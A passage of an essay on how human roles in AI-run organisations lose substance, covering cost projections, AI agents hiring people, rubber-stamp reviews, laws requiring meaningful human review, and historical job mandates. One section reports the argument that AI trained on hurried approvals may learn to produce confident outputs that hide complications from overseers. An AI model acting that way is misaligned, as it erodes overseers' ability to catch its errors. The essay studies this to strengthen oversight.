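Korinek and Juelfs don't say when any of these might fail, but they give a formula for how quickly machines could undercut people. If the cost of replacing a worker halves every two years, it takes 2 log₂(*c*ₘ/*c*₀) years to fall from its present level, *c*ₘ, to the cost of keeping a human alive, *c*₀. With *c*ₘ = $1 billion and *c*₀ = $1,000, that is about 40 years. If the halving continued for another ten years, the machine would cost about $31, and a customer who wanted a human would have to pay at least 32 times as much. Only customers with a strong preference for a human might pay that. Even then, there might be too few nostalgic jobs to keep general wages above subsistence.

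Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects the price difference to favour the human. When AI makes ordinary goods very cheap, people can buy more with their incomes, and he thinks they will spend a larger share on things whose value depends on who provides them. He calls this part of the economy the "relational sector" and includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and craft work. Farming provides a precedent. It employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today, because spending and jobs moved elsewhere as food became cheap. Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributes over three quarters of such shifts to rising incomes and only about a quarter to changes in relative prices.

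He also offers evidence that people value human work differently. In an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints after learning how much AI had been involved in making them. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, added 44% to the value of human-made work but only 21% to the value of AI-made work. People seem to assume that a machine could reproduce anything it has made. Starbucks tried running its cafes with fewer workers and more automation, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store.

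Neither example applies well to the offices discussed here. A print is valuable partly because other people can't have it, but exclusivity doesn't make a tax inspector's work more valuable. Starbucks customers come partly to sit in a pleasant room, so the company's experience is weak evidence about whether they would miss a human in the accounts department. The argument is strongest for work that people enjoy receiving from someone in person.

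The economist Philip Trammell raises a deeper objection in a comment on Imas's essay. Since the Dark Ages, the rich seem to have spent a larger share of their money on human performers than the poor have. People today are hundreds of times richer than people were then, yet they spend almost nothing on human performers, presumably because inventors kept giving them new things to buy. Advanced AI would make existing goods cheaper, but it would also speed up invention. Who is right depends on whether rising incomes push spending towards human services faster than new machine-made products pull it away.

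Imas accepts that labour's share of total income may shrink, and argues only that the relational sector will remain substantial. He also thinks his account fits rich countries best, and has written elsewhere that demand could collapse if most workers lost their wages. His argument makes the second of Korinek and Juelfs's assumptions more plausible, but it still depends on the third. One job he expects to grow is "provenance certifier", which suggests that it won't always be easy to tell human work from machine work.

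How much influence the human needs depends on what the customer is buying. A therapist's patient wants someone who listens and decides what to say next, and would feel cheated to learn that an AI system was dictating every sentence through an earpiece. The therapist therefore needs real influence over the session. A hotel guest who just likes to see a human at the desk gets what she wants even if the system makes every decision about prices and refunds. Neither worker needs a say in how the clinic or hotel is run, so customer preference can protect millions of jobs without giving anyone power over the institution.

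### Access

Software agents can't do physical work such as carrying a crate up the stairs, so in 2026 some of them began to hire people for it. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, an online marketplace for this purpose, on 1 February. People list their skills and hourly rates, and an agent picks someone, assigns the task and pays in cryptocurrency when it is done. The agent usually hires on behalf of a company or developer who has connected it to the site, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026).

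Most of the work is errands. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports that an agent helping to run a convention paid a person to deliver beer when supplies ran low. Other advertisements offered $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington and $100 an hour to play exhibition badminton. JURIST's examples include checking whether a shop's address exists and holding up a street sign for a photo. RentAHuman says in its profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator that it also supplies people for an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat and collects data for AI and robotics companies.

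The scale of this hiring is doubtful. By July the platform was claiming more than 776,000 sign-ups, but that figure doesn't measure how many people got work. Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that when the site claimed over 70,000 people, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. One $40 job, to collect a parcel from a post office, attracted 30 applicants but remained undone. An Ars Technica reporter earned nothing in two days on the site (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026). These cases show that agents can hire people and sometimes do, but not that they need many of them.

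These examples also show that access may not be enough to keep anyone in a role. The convention's agent needed someone for an hour, and any adult with a car could have done the job. The person who delivered the beer had no influence over what to buy or whom to serve. The person who checks a shop's address has slightly more influence, because an agent that can't see the street has to rely on her report.

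Opening a bank account or signing a lease ties the organisation to a particular person for longer. Its motive for keeping that person depends partly on other people's legal duties. A bank has to identify its customers, for example, so an AI-run business may need a human to open an account even if no law requires the business itself to employ one. If the law changed to let banks accept AI agents as customers, the business would lose its reason to keep that person. Argentina's draft company law is designed to remove people from companies but still includes a human signatory, which shows how such a role could survive.

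A signatory who holds an account in her own name may be able to empty or close it. She needs formal authority to be useful, but the controller has good reason to stop her from using it independently, for instance by splitting the accounts among several people or by contractually requiring her to follow the system's instructions. The organisation would no longer need couriers if robots were cheap enough, or signatories if the law recognised AI agents.

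### What the controller gains by sharing power

A controller that decides to keep a human must also decide how much power to give her. Power is costly. She needs time to read each case, decisions wait while she does, and she will sometimes block a good one. Let Δ*c* be this extra cost and Δ*b* the extra benefit that the controller gets when she can change decisions as well as appear to make them. A controller that cares only about its own interest gives her real influence if

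Δ*b* > Δ*c*.

For acceptance, the court experiments suggest that Δ*b* is close to zero, because participants thought a brief review was as fair as a thorough one. For blame and access, it may be negative, since a director who can refuse a contract or empty an account is a risk to the controller. It is positive when customers pay for a person's own attention or judgement, but only for the service they receive. People who held real power have kept monarchs for much the same reasons, without needing to let them govern.

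The controller may also want a human to catch the system's mistakes, which requires giving her the power to stop a decision. The controller then has a selfish reason to share power, as long as the benefit of catching mistakes outweighs the harm from delays. If the system improves until that is no longer true, the wholesaler's owner may still want the director to have lunch with suppliers and sign the contracts, but has no reason to let her refuse to sign.

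## How does a required human role lose its substance?

A firm can fill a post that the law requires but leave its holder with nothing to decide, whether it plans this or drifts into it. To decide differently from the machine, a person needs time, power and the ability to judge, and may lack any one of these while having the others. A reviewer with too many cases has too little time, and a nominee whom the firm hires for the use of her name has no power. A reviewer who has come to depend on the machine may have time and power but be unable to tell when it is wrong.

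### Too many decisions

In 2023 the US news organisation ProPublica described how the health insurer Cigna refused certain claims. A system called PxDx checked whether each claim was for a test or treatment that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, a company doctor signed the refusal, usually in a batch with many others. Many states required a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refused it on medical grounds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

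At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors working full time for the two months. Cigna disputed the account, saying that its PxDx system sped up payment for routine claims and that nobody went without care because the reviews came after treatment. Its reply is relevant to how much harm the refusals did, but no doctor can weigh a medical question in 1.2 seconds. PxDx was a fairly simple matching program, so a role can lose its substance this way without advanced AI.

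US mortgage companies did something similar with sworn statements. In many states a lender must go to court to repossess a home, and lenders usually supported their case with an affidavit, sworn by someone with personal knowledge of the loan records. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month without checking most of what he was swearing to. That is roughly one a minute during working hours. GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states in September 2010, and in 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states, which also covered other misconduct.

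The law on affidavits required the signatory to know the facts, which made it a substance rule. In practice it worked for years as a presence rule, because courts accepted the signature and rarely asked whether the signatory knew the facts. That practice broke down when homeowners' lawyers questioned Stephan under oath.

A required human role can lose its substance without anyone intending it. Suppose a reviewer spends six minutes on each case and handles 80 a day. Her firm buys an AI system that prepares cases much faster, and the number reaching her rises tenfold while the budget for reviewers stays the same. She now has 36 seconds for each case, though her job title, authority and training haven't changed.

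### Hired for the name

In the 1990s, companies could often reduce their taxes if their directors appeared to manage them from somewhere with low taxes. Residents of Sark, a Channel Island with about 600 inhabitants and no income tax, served as these directors. Andrew Edwards's 1998 review of financial regulation in the Crown dependencies estimated that Sark residents held about 15,000 directorships. Three residents held between 1,600 and 3,000 each. Someone with 3,000 directorships who worked 2,000 hours a year could spend 40 minutes of that time on each company.

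More time would have made little difference to the nominee directors, because their job was to sign what the real owners sent. A law passed in 2000 required professional directors in the Bailiwick of Guernsey, which includes Sark, to get a licence if they held more than six directorships. That stops anyone from holding thousands of directorships without supervision, but a nominee with six companies can still sign whatever the owners send.

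Some American medical practices have a similar structure. Many states allow only licensed doctors to own a medical practice, so an investor sets up a management company and finds a doctor to hold the shares. The practice then signs a long-term contract for the management company to handle its billing, staffing and finances. A second agreement often limits who can buy the doctor's shares and lets the management company transfer them to another doctor it chooses. One doctor can own many practices on paper this way, but the company can replace him if he uses his formal authority as owner.

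Oregon's Senate Bill 951, passed in 2025, limits when people who own or work for a management company can also control the medical practice it manages. It also limits agreements that let the company control the practice's shares. Existing arrangements have until 2029 to comply. California's Senate Bill 351, passed the same year, forbids private equity groups and hedge funds to interfere with the professional judgement of doctors and dentists. For example, they may not decide how many patients a doctor sees in a given time, which also protects the doctor from having to see too many.

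Both laws target contracts that take away the owner's power, which seems more promising than checking who the owner is. A legislature could do the same for the director of an AI-run company by voiding any agreement that obliges her to follow the system's instructions. UK directors already have a duty to exercise independent judgement. But they owe that duty to the company, and an owner who wanted a figurehead is unlikely to have the company sue a director for breaching it.

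### Unable to judge without the machine

Dependence on AI can strip a role of its substance even when the firm wants its reviewer to do the job well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system can do by itself, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures.

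The argument has three steps. First, an AI agent asks its user for one approval after another, mostly for harmless actions, and she stops paying close attention. Second, because she no longer does the work herself, she loses the skill and the feel for the situation that would let her notice a mistake. Third, her approvals may go back to the developer as evidence that the system performed well. If developers train the system on them, it may learn to produce whatever a tired person approves quickly, such as confident summaries and plans that leave out the complications. Mistakes then become harder to spot in the next round of oversight.

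*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper, presents the last step as a potential feedback loop. There is more evidence for the first two steps, including decades of research on automation and recent accounts from programmers who supervise coding agents.

Two studies from 2025 help to distinguish relying too much on a machine in the moment from losing the skill to work without it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups. Every doctor worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's advice on each. One group received sound advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical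 adjustment. The effect was presumably larger in the three cases with planted errors, since the average also includes the three without them. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Budzyń and colleagues, examines doctors' skill at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. Doctors there still did some colonoscopies without it. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

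The Polish study wasn't randomised, and the patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods. If the AI did cause the fall, a hospital might still accept it, as long as doctors with the system find more growths than doctors without it. The fall looks much worse where a law relies on the doctor to catch the system's mistakes, because she needs her unaided skill to do that.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent carries out a plan of many steps that the user must authorise as it goes. This plausibly explains why adaptation would be harder, but not why it would fail. Their worry about beginners seems more serious. Someone who learns a trade with an agent may never acquire the knowledge needed to supervise it,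 and rest or extra time would not make up for that. Dominski and colleagues measured a fall in young workers in AI-exposed occupations, which could add to this problem because today's beginners would normally become the experienced reviewers of the 2040s.

### Laws against the rubber stamp

Courts and legislatures have begun to require that the human role have substance. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is one attempt to do this, but earlier litigation involving Uber had already raised the question of what counts as a real human decision.

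Several drivers sued Uber after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that employees at its office in Kraków had reviewed the cases, and in 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as human intervention. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that the employees' part was not much more than symbolic. Uber hadn't shown, for example, what qualifications or knowledge the employees had. The decisions therefore counted as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR.

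In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority later fined Uber €824,990,000 in a simpler case, in which it found that no human took part in decisions to suspend or remove drivers. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), from 2018 to 2022 Uber's software tracked drivers' behaviour and customer ratings, suspended accounts for suspected fraud and permanently removed some drivers whose ratings stayed low. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, notes that the regulator found a second breach, because Uber hadn't told drivers that these decisions were automated. Uber is appealing and says that people take part in these decisions today.

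The case began in 2020, when the French regulator received a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). The fine came six years later. It is one of the largest under the GDPR, but it punishes leaving the human role unfilled. The 2023 judgment is therefore the better precedent against filling the role in name only.

#### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

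The UK wrote a similar idea into statute with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If a regulator can show that a person clicked "approve" without thinking, that click no longer exempts the decision from the rules on solely automated decisions.

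The same Act also made solely automated decisions easier to take. Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For most other significant decisions, a firm can now fully automate the decision if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. In Baum and Laux's terms, the UK has replaced many gates with switches that work after the event. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, so a future minister could tighten or loosen the standard.

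*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes a September 2026 report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which states that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop isn't enough. The committee wants a reviewer who is informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a scientific adviser to the UK government writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. He cites Ben Green's review of 41 policies requiring human oversight, which found that they often assume people can do things that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably. A strict definition of meaningful involvement doesn't make people able to do those things, but it lets a court say that a particular reviewer fell short.

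#### California: corroborate before dismissing

California's SB 947, which its supporters call the No Robo Bosses Act, applies to dismissals and disciplinary decisions from July 2027. *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the sponsor's office pointed to workplace monitoring products that had led to mistaken firings. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026) forbids an employer to rely solely on an automated system for such a decision. If the employer relies primarily on the system, a human must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the system's output if the human can't corroborate the decision or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

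An earlier, stricter version of the law would have required the reviewer to carry out an "independent investigation", according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The final law lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with the same data the system used, or with other material such as personnel files, peer reviews or witness interviews.

A human reviewer who checks only the data an AI system used can catch errors in the system's reasoning, but she will usually miss errors in the data. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a packer because he handled 60 parcels an hour against a target of 90. The reviewer can confirm the figure of 60 in the system's data, but she won't learn that the scanner at his station was broken unless she speaks to someone or looks elsewhere.

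SB 947 does usefully put the burden of proof on the employer once someone has shown that it used such a system for a disciplinary decision. The employer must then demonstrate that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the law. It must also tell the worker in writing that a human reviewed and corroborated the decision, but an employer whose reviewer is only a figurehead can send the same letter. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, although a public prosecutor or the state's Labor Commissioner can also seek punitive damages in court.

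#### Colorado: if the reviewer saw the score, it counted

Colorado starts from the opposite suspicion, that the machine's output probably mattered. Its law on automated decisions, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers important decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters, but only if a tool "materially influences" the decision. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), this means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. Without further rules, an employer could avoid the law by claiming that its recruiter had looked at the score and made up her own mind.

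The state's attorney general adopted rules in November 2026 that make this harder. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the main provision. If a tool gives a person a rank, score or recommendation and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the rules presume that it had a material influence. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker:

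- independently reviewed substantial information other than the output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority and the expertise for that review.

A decision that contradicted the output also counts as evidence. In the rules' example, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the scores, but she can probably rebut it if she has evidence of her review. A manager who hires the first person on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut the presumption.

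Business groups objected to the October draft, which applied the presumption when the outcome matched the tool's output. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the draft confused correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who reached the same answer as the tool on her own would fall under the presumption, and an accurate tool would trigger it more often than an inaccurate one.

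He is right that agreement doesn't show influence. But only the employer knows what its reviewer did, so it makes sense for the employer to supply the evidence. Losing the argument also harms the employer less than the objection implies, because it then has to follow the law's rules on notices and appeals but hasn't been found to discriminate. The more worrying error is the opposite one, where an employer with excellent records and a powerless reviewer persuades the state that the law doesn't apply.

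California's separate privacy rules, which take effect on the same day, offer an even larger reward for human review, because they cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a firm shows human involvement if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. The employment law firm Littler points out that employers can take a tool out of these rules entirely by meeting that test, although this may be impractical when AI ranks thousands of applicants for a few jobs. This kind of exemption encourages the appearance of real review as much as real review itself.

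In Colorado, a rejected applicant can also ask for a human review afterwards. *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*, a summary by the law firm Lathrop GPM, says the reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, adds protection from retaliation and from steering by senior managers. It also bars the use of automated decision tools to help with the review, and Staney finds the same ban in the adopted rules. The ban is the most direct legal response to dependence, because it requires reviewers to be able to judge without the machine.

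But the right applies only as far as review is "commercially reasonable", and the August draft lets a firm cite its size, the cost of each review and a shortage of qualified reviewers. For severe and irreversible denials of a basic need, such as housing, the draft presumes that review is reasonable. In its example of a refused store credit card, the reviewer confirms that the tool worked as designed and that the applicant's score was below the threshold. She doesn't have to look at the underlying evidence, and she has no say over whether the threshold made sense for this applicant.

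The law that the Colorado General Assembly passed does not cover tools that only summarise or organise information for a human, without producing a score or recommendation. As with Texas's exemption for administrative support, a summary could still determine the decision. In its August notice, the Colorado Department of Law proposed wording that partly addresses this by treating any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" as an inference. That might cover a summary that called an applicant unreliable, but one that left out the applicant's best evidence would be harder to catch.

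None of this has been tried in practice. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and firms get 60 days to correct a violation. According to Staney, a court order has suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

### What would prove that a review was real?

A rule requiring meaningful human review is only as effective as the evidence that can distinguish real reviews from staged ones. Colorado's August draft requires a firm to keep a record of each appeal with the reviewer's identity and training, timestamps, the evidence available to her, her decision and written reasons. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest measures such as having reviewers record their own view before they see the system's, and planting known errors to see which reviewers catch them. A firm that wanted a reviewer in name only could produce most of this evidence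 with little effort.

| Evidence | How a firm could produce it without a real review |
|---|---|
| Minutes spent on each case | Disable the "approve" button for five minutes |
| Written reasons | Have an AI system draft them |
| Training and authority | Issue certificates and a job description |
| Decisions that differ from the system's | Tell the reviewer to reverse a few cases that don't matter |
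| A verdict recorded before the score appears | Show her a second system's verdict first |
| Planted errors caught | Plant obvious ones, or warn her |

Some of these ways of faking a review cost more than others. AI-drafted reasons cost almost nothing, but forcing the reviewer to wait five minutes uses up most of the money the firm hoped to save, and a reviewer with nothing else to do might read the file.

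Override rates deserve particular suspicion, because both Colorado's adopted rules and its August draft treat disagreement with the machine as a sign of real review. A low rate may mean that the reviewer is asleep or that the system is very good. A higher one may mean that she is alert or that her manager has given her a quota of reversals. What matters is whether she rejects the right cases. Let *h* be the share of wrong outputs that she rejects and *f* the share of correct outputs that she rejects. Her contribution shows in the difference,

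*d* = *h* − *f*.

A reviewer who approves everything has *h* = 0 and *f* = 0, so *d* = 0. A reviewer who rejects 5% of cases at random has *h* = 0.05 and *f* = 0.05, so *d* is still 0 despite a reasonable number of overrides. A reviewer who catches 28 of 40 wrong outputs (*h* = 0.70) and rejects 3% of the correct ones (*f* = 0.03) has *d* = 0.67.

Measuring *h* requires knowing which outputs are wrong, which an inspector can ensure by planting errors. Planted errors become more useful as AI improves, because a system that rarely fails makes very few mistakes of its own on which to test the reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance that firms could use for other purposes, and that people will start to work towards whatever the firm measures. To limit this, a regulator could prepare the errors itself, mix them with ordinary cases and keep them secret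 from the firm. It would need to use fictional applicants or have a way to withdraw the case before a real person lost a job or a treatment.

A firm could still cheat by running a second AI system that flags suspicious cases to the reviewer, who rejects whatever it flags. Her *d* would be high even though the second system had made her decisions. Colorado's ban on AI assistance would make this illegal in an appeal, but timestamps wouldn't show it. To detect it, an inspector would have to give her some cases in a room without the system. This test would also expose a reviewer whose skill had faded, even if her employer had been honest.

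Catching an error shows that a reviewer can judge, but a nominee with no real power may judge just as well. To test her power, the inspector has to check whether her rejection changed the decision, preferably in a case where the change cost the firm money. It would also help to know what happened to reviewers who rejected a lot. If they tend to lose their jobs or move to other duties within a few months, reviewers have very little of the authority their job descriptions give them.

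This kind of testing suits decisions that someone can mark as right or wrong, such as whether a claim meets an insurer's written criteria. It is a poor fit for the wholesaler's director, because nobody can plant a clearly wrong business strategy among her contracts, and an honest director and a figurehead might sign the same ones. A better test for her is the one Stephan failed, being asked under oath why she signed. The company's owner could have the AI system coach her beforehand, but if the questions are detailed enough, she will have to learn a good deal about the contracts to answer them. Even then, only the owner's reaction to a refusal would show whether she could have refused to sign.

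## How long have jobs survived by law after machines could do the work?

New Jersey still bans drivers from filling their own tanks, about fifty years after most American petrol stations began to switch to self-service. US railways kept firemen, who had shovelled coal and tended the boiler on steam engines, for decades after switching to diesel. In both cases a rule kept people in jobs that many employers would have cut. The cases differ in who paid for the rule, who could change it and how much the workers did to defend it.

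### Firemen on diesel locomotives

In February 1937 the firemen's union and most US railways signed the National Diesel Agreement, which required a fireman on nearly every diesel or electric locomotive, apart from light yard engines and some commuter trains. The agreement cost the railways very little at the time. The large companies ran 218 diesels and 43,624 steam locomotives in 1937, according to the railways' own figures in the *Report to the President* (1985) by Emergency Board No. 208, a panel that President Reagan appointed to investigate a later dispute. Six of the nine railways on the negotiating committee owned no diesels.

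By 1960 the change to diesel was complete, and the promise covered almost the whole fleet. A presidential commission heard evidence for 96 days and concluded in 1962 that thousands of firemen were not essential to safety or efficiency. The union refused to give up the posts. When a national strike threatened in 1963, Congress imposed arbitration for the first time in a rail dispute.

In November 1963, the arbitrators let the railways drop firemen from 90% of freight and yard crews and let the union choose the 10% that would keep them. Firemen with more than ten years' service could stay in engine work. Those with two to ten years also kept their rights, but the railways could move them to comparable jobs with guaranteed earnings for five years. Most of those with two years or less lost their jobs and received severance pay.

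The award lasted two years, during which the railways cut about 18,000 of the roughly 30,000 disputed jobs. The union then demanded many of them back. According to Emergency Board No. 177's *Report to the President* (1970), the railways calculated that restoring all 18,000 would have cost $233 million in 1969, or nearly $13,000 per job. The industry's total bill for firemen would have been about two thirds of its net operating income. The panel saw no need for firemen on freight and yard diesels "except under rare operating conditions".

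About 20,000 firemen remained in 1970, including those on passenger trains. An agreement in 1972 made the post largely a training position for future engineers (train drivers) and stopped requiring a fireman on any particular freight or yard run. By 1985 about 5,000 of the jobs were left, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs*. That September, Emergency Board No. 208 recommended abolishing the post by attrition, so that railways would not replace firemen who left. A national agreement adopted attrition the following month.

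The firemen still kept a lookout, made small repairs and could take over if the engineer fell ill, and the 1963 arbitrators rejected the charge that railways were paying them to do nothing. But another crew member could usually do these things, so the benefit of a fireman (*b* in the earlier inequality) was above zero and well below his cost, *c*. The union's ability to stop the trains made up the difference, because a strike penalizes a railway much as a fine does.

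### What a statute added

Arkansas's "full-crew" laws of 1907 and 1913 required six-person crews, including a fireman, on longer freight trains and for moving wagons in cities. Every steam engine needed a fireman anyway, so at first the practical effect was to add a third brakeman or yard helper. Half a century later, the same wording protected the fireman's job on diesel engines, which the legislators of 1907 had not considered.

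In 1966 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a federal arbitration award on firemen's jobs did not override state full-crew laws. A railway could therefore run a freight train without a fireman in a neighbouring state but had to add one at the Arkansas border.

The railways asked the courts to strike the laws down. In *Chicago, Rock Island and Pacific Railroad Co. v. Hardin* (1967), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas agreed. It found that by the mid-1950s firemen on freight diesels generally no longer performed significant safety functions, and that compliance was very expensive. The railways put the cost at $7.6 million a year.

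The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1968. It noted that the $7.6 million left out offsetting costs, such as the extra pay of engineers who worked without a fireman. More importantly, it held that because the evidence conflicted, the people and their elected representatives, not judges, should decide how much a little more safety was worth.

The railways therefore needed voters to repeal the full-crew laws. Arkansas voters had already rejected repeal in 1958, by 55.5% to 44.5% (Ballotpedia's *Arkansas Repeal of Full Crew Laws, Initiative 1 (1958)*). They rejected it again in 1970, by 54.1% to 45.9% (Ballotpedia's *Arkansas Full Railroad Crew Laws, Initiated Act 1 (1970)*), but approved it in November 1972 with 62.7% of the vote.

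The 1972 measure protected current employees against losing their jobs or earnings, according to Ballotpedia's *Arkansas Full Railroad Crew Laws, Initiated Act 1 (1972)*, whereas the site's account of the 1970 measure mentions no such protection. The union's position may also have softened. Emergency Board No. 177 had recommended in 1970 that the union stop opposing the repeal of full-crew laws, and the union signed the national agreement on firemen less than four months before the 1972 vote. The vote totals don't show how much either factor mattered, but protecting current jobs makes repeal easier to vote for.

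The Arkansas statute survived the arbitration award that let railways elsewhere cut most of the disputed jobs, and it lasted nine more years. A few arbitrators could end job protection based on a contract, but ending the statute required persuading judges, legislators or a majority of voters. Still, a single vote ended the statute's force, and some firemen protected only by a contract kept their jobs for more than a decade after that.

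States that passed full-crew laws may have had stronger unions or more sympathetic voters to begin with, so the form of the rule shouldn't be credited with all of the difference. Arkansas had the strictest requirements in the country. New York repealed two of its three full-crew laws in 1966 but kept the one that required a fireman. Crew size is still disputed. A bill introduced in September 2025 would nullify the federal two-person rule, according to Progressive Railroading's *GOP takes another whack at FRA's train-crew rule* (2025).

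### Petrol pump attendants

New Jersey banned self-service petrol stations in 1949. Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026) traces the ban to a small station that began offering cheaper petrol to drivers who pumped it themselves. Larger competitors petitioned for a ban, citing safety and jobs. The safety argument had some force, since pumps were then more complicated and more dangerous. Oregon passed its own ban in 1951.

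Pumps became safer, and stations elsewhere moved to self-service from the 1970s, but New Jersey still bans it. Drivers who pump their own petrol there risk a fine of $50 to $250 for the first offence and $500 for each later one. An estimated 7,000 attendants work in the state.

FDU Poll's *NJ Voters Still Prefer Full Service at the Pumps* (2026) surveyed 1,211 registered voters in June and found that 64% supported the ban and 24% opposed it, almost the same as in 2012. Support was slightly higher among voters aged 30 and under (68%) than among those over 65 (61%), so the ban may outlast the generation that grew up with it.

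Poll results on self-service petrol depend on how the question is worded. Michigan Public (2022) reported that 73% of people in one poll preferred an attendant to fill the tank, but that 54% in another would accept self-service if full service stayed available. Outside New Jersey, US drivers can choose between the two, and full service, which usually costs more, has become rare. People seem to like having an attendant but are less willing to pay extra for one. Under New Jersey's law, the price of petrol includes the attendant's cost, so drivers don't see it separately.

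That payment is small. Melo (2024), in *Self-service bans and gasoline prices*, studied what happened when Oregon allowed self-service in counties with fewer than 40,000 people at the start of 2018. An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Poor New Jersey the benefits of self-service gasoline* (2022), reported that prices there fell by 4.4 cents a gallon relative to other counties. A household with three drivers would save about $90 a year.

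The New Jersey ban also has organised defenders. In 2022 the New Jersey State AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, campaigned with groups for immigrants and disabled people against a bill to allow self-service, though the federation acknowledged that few or none of the attendants belonged to a union. The Speaker of the state Assembly later said he didn't expect to put any repeal bill to a vote while he held the post, because thousands of people would lose their jobs (Lakewood Alerts' *New Jersey Assembly Leader Slams Door on Self-Serve Gas Push*). Legislators still introduced another bill in January 2026 (LegiPlex's *Motorist Fueling Choice and Convenience Act*, 2026).

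New Jersey's association of station owners had opposed lifting the ban on self-service petrol, but it came to support it in the mid-2010s because members found it harder to hire people willing to pump petrol, according to CSP Daily News. Oregon's owners had the same difficulty, and a staff summary from the Oregon Legislature lists it among the issues legislators discussed before ending the statewide ban. The governor signed the repeal in August 2023, 72 years after the ban began (Fortune, 2023).

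Even then, Oregon kept part of the mandate. Stations in the most populous counties must still employ an attendant, may make no more than half their pumps self-service, and must charge the same price at both kinds of pump, according to OPB's *Self-serve gas will be legal in Oregon when governor signs bill* (2023). Because self-service is no cheaper, drivers have less reason to use it.

Employment figures don't yet show a collapse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that in May 2022 Oregon had 7,030 vehicle service attendants, a category that also includes people who change oil or repair tyres (*Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2022*). Its estimate fell to 5,950 in May 2023, before the repeal, which fits the owners' complaint about hiring. The estimate for May 2024, after the repeal, was 6,080, but the bureau pools three years of surveys for each estimate, so that figure would reflect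 only part of any sudden drop.

### Lift operators, who mostly had no mandate

Push-button lifts that passengers could operate existed by the 1890s. They handled heavy traffic poorly, so tall office buildings needed operators until about 1950, when manufacturers began selling systems that could run a whole bank of lifts automatically. After that, usually no general law stopped owners from removing operators, though some local codes required an attendant in certain lifts, and union contracts in cities such as New York slowed the change.

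Owners still had reasons to keep lift operators. Many passengers distrusted a lift without one, and an operator in uniform made a building look expensive. In September 1945, a strike by about 15,000 New York lift operators and other building staff kept many office workers from their desks for days. The strike showed how much the city needed the operators, but it probably also made automatic lifts more attractive to owners.

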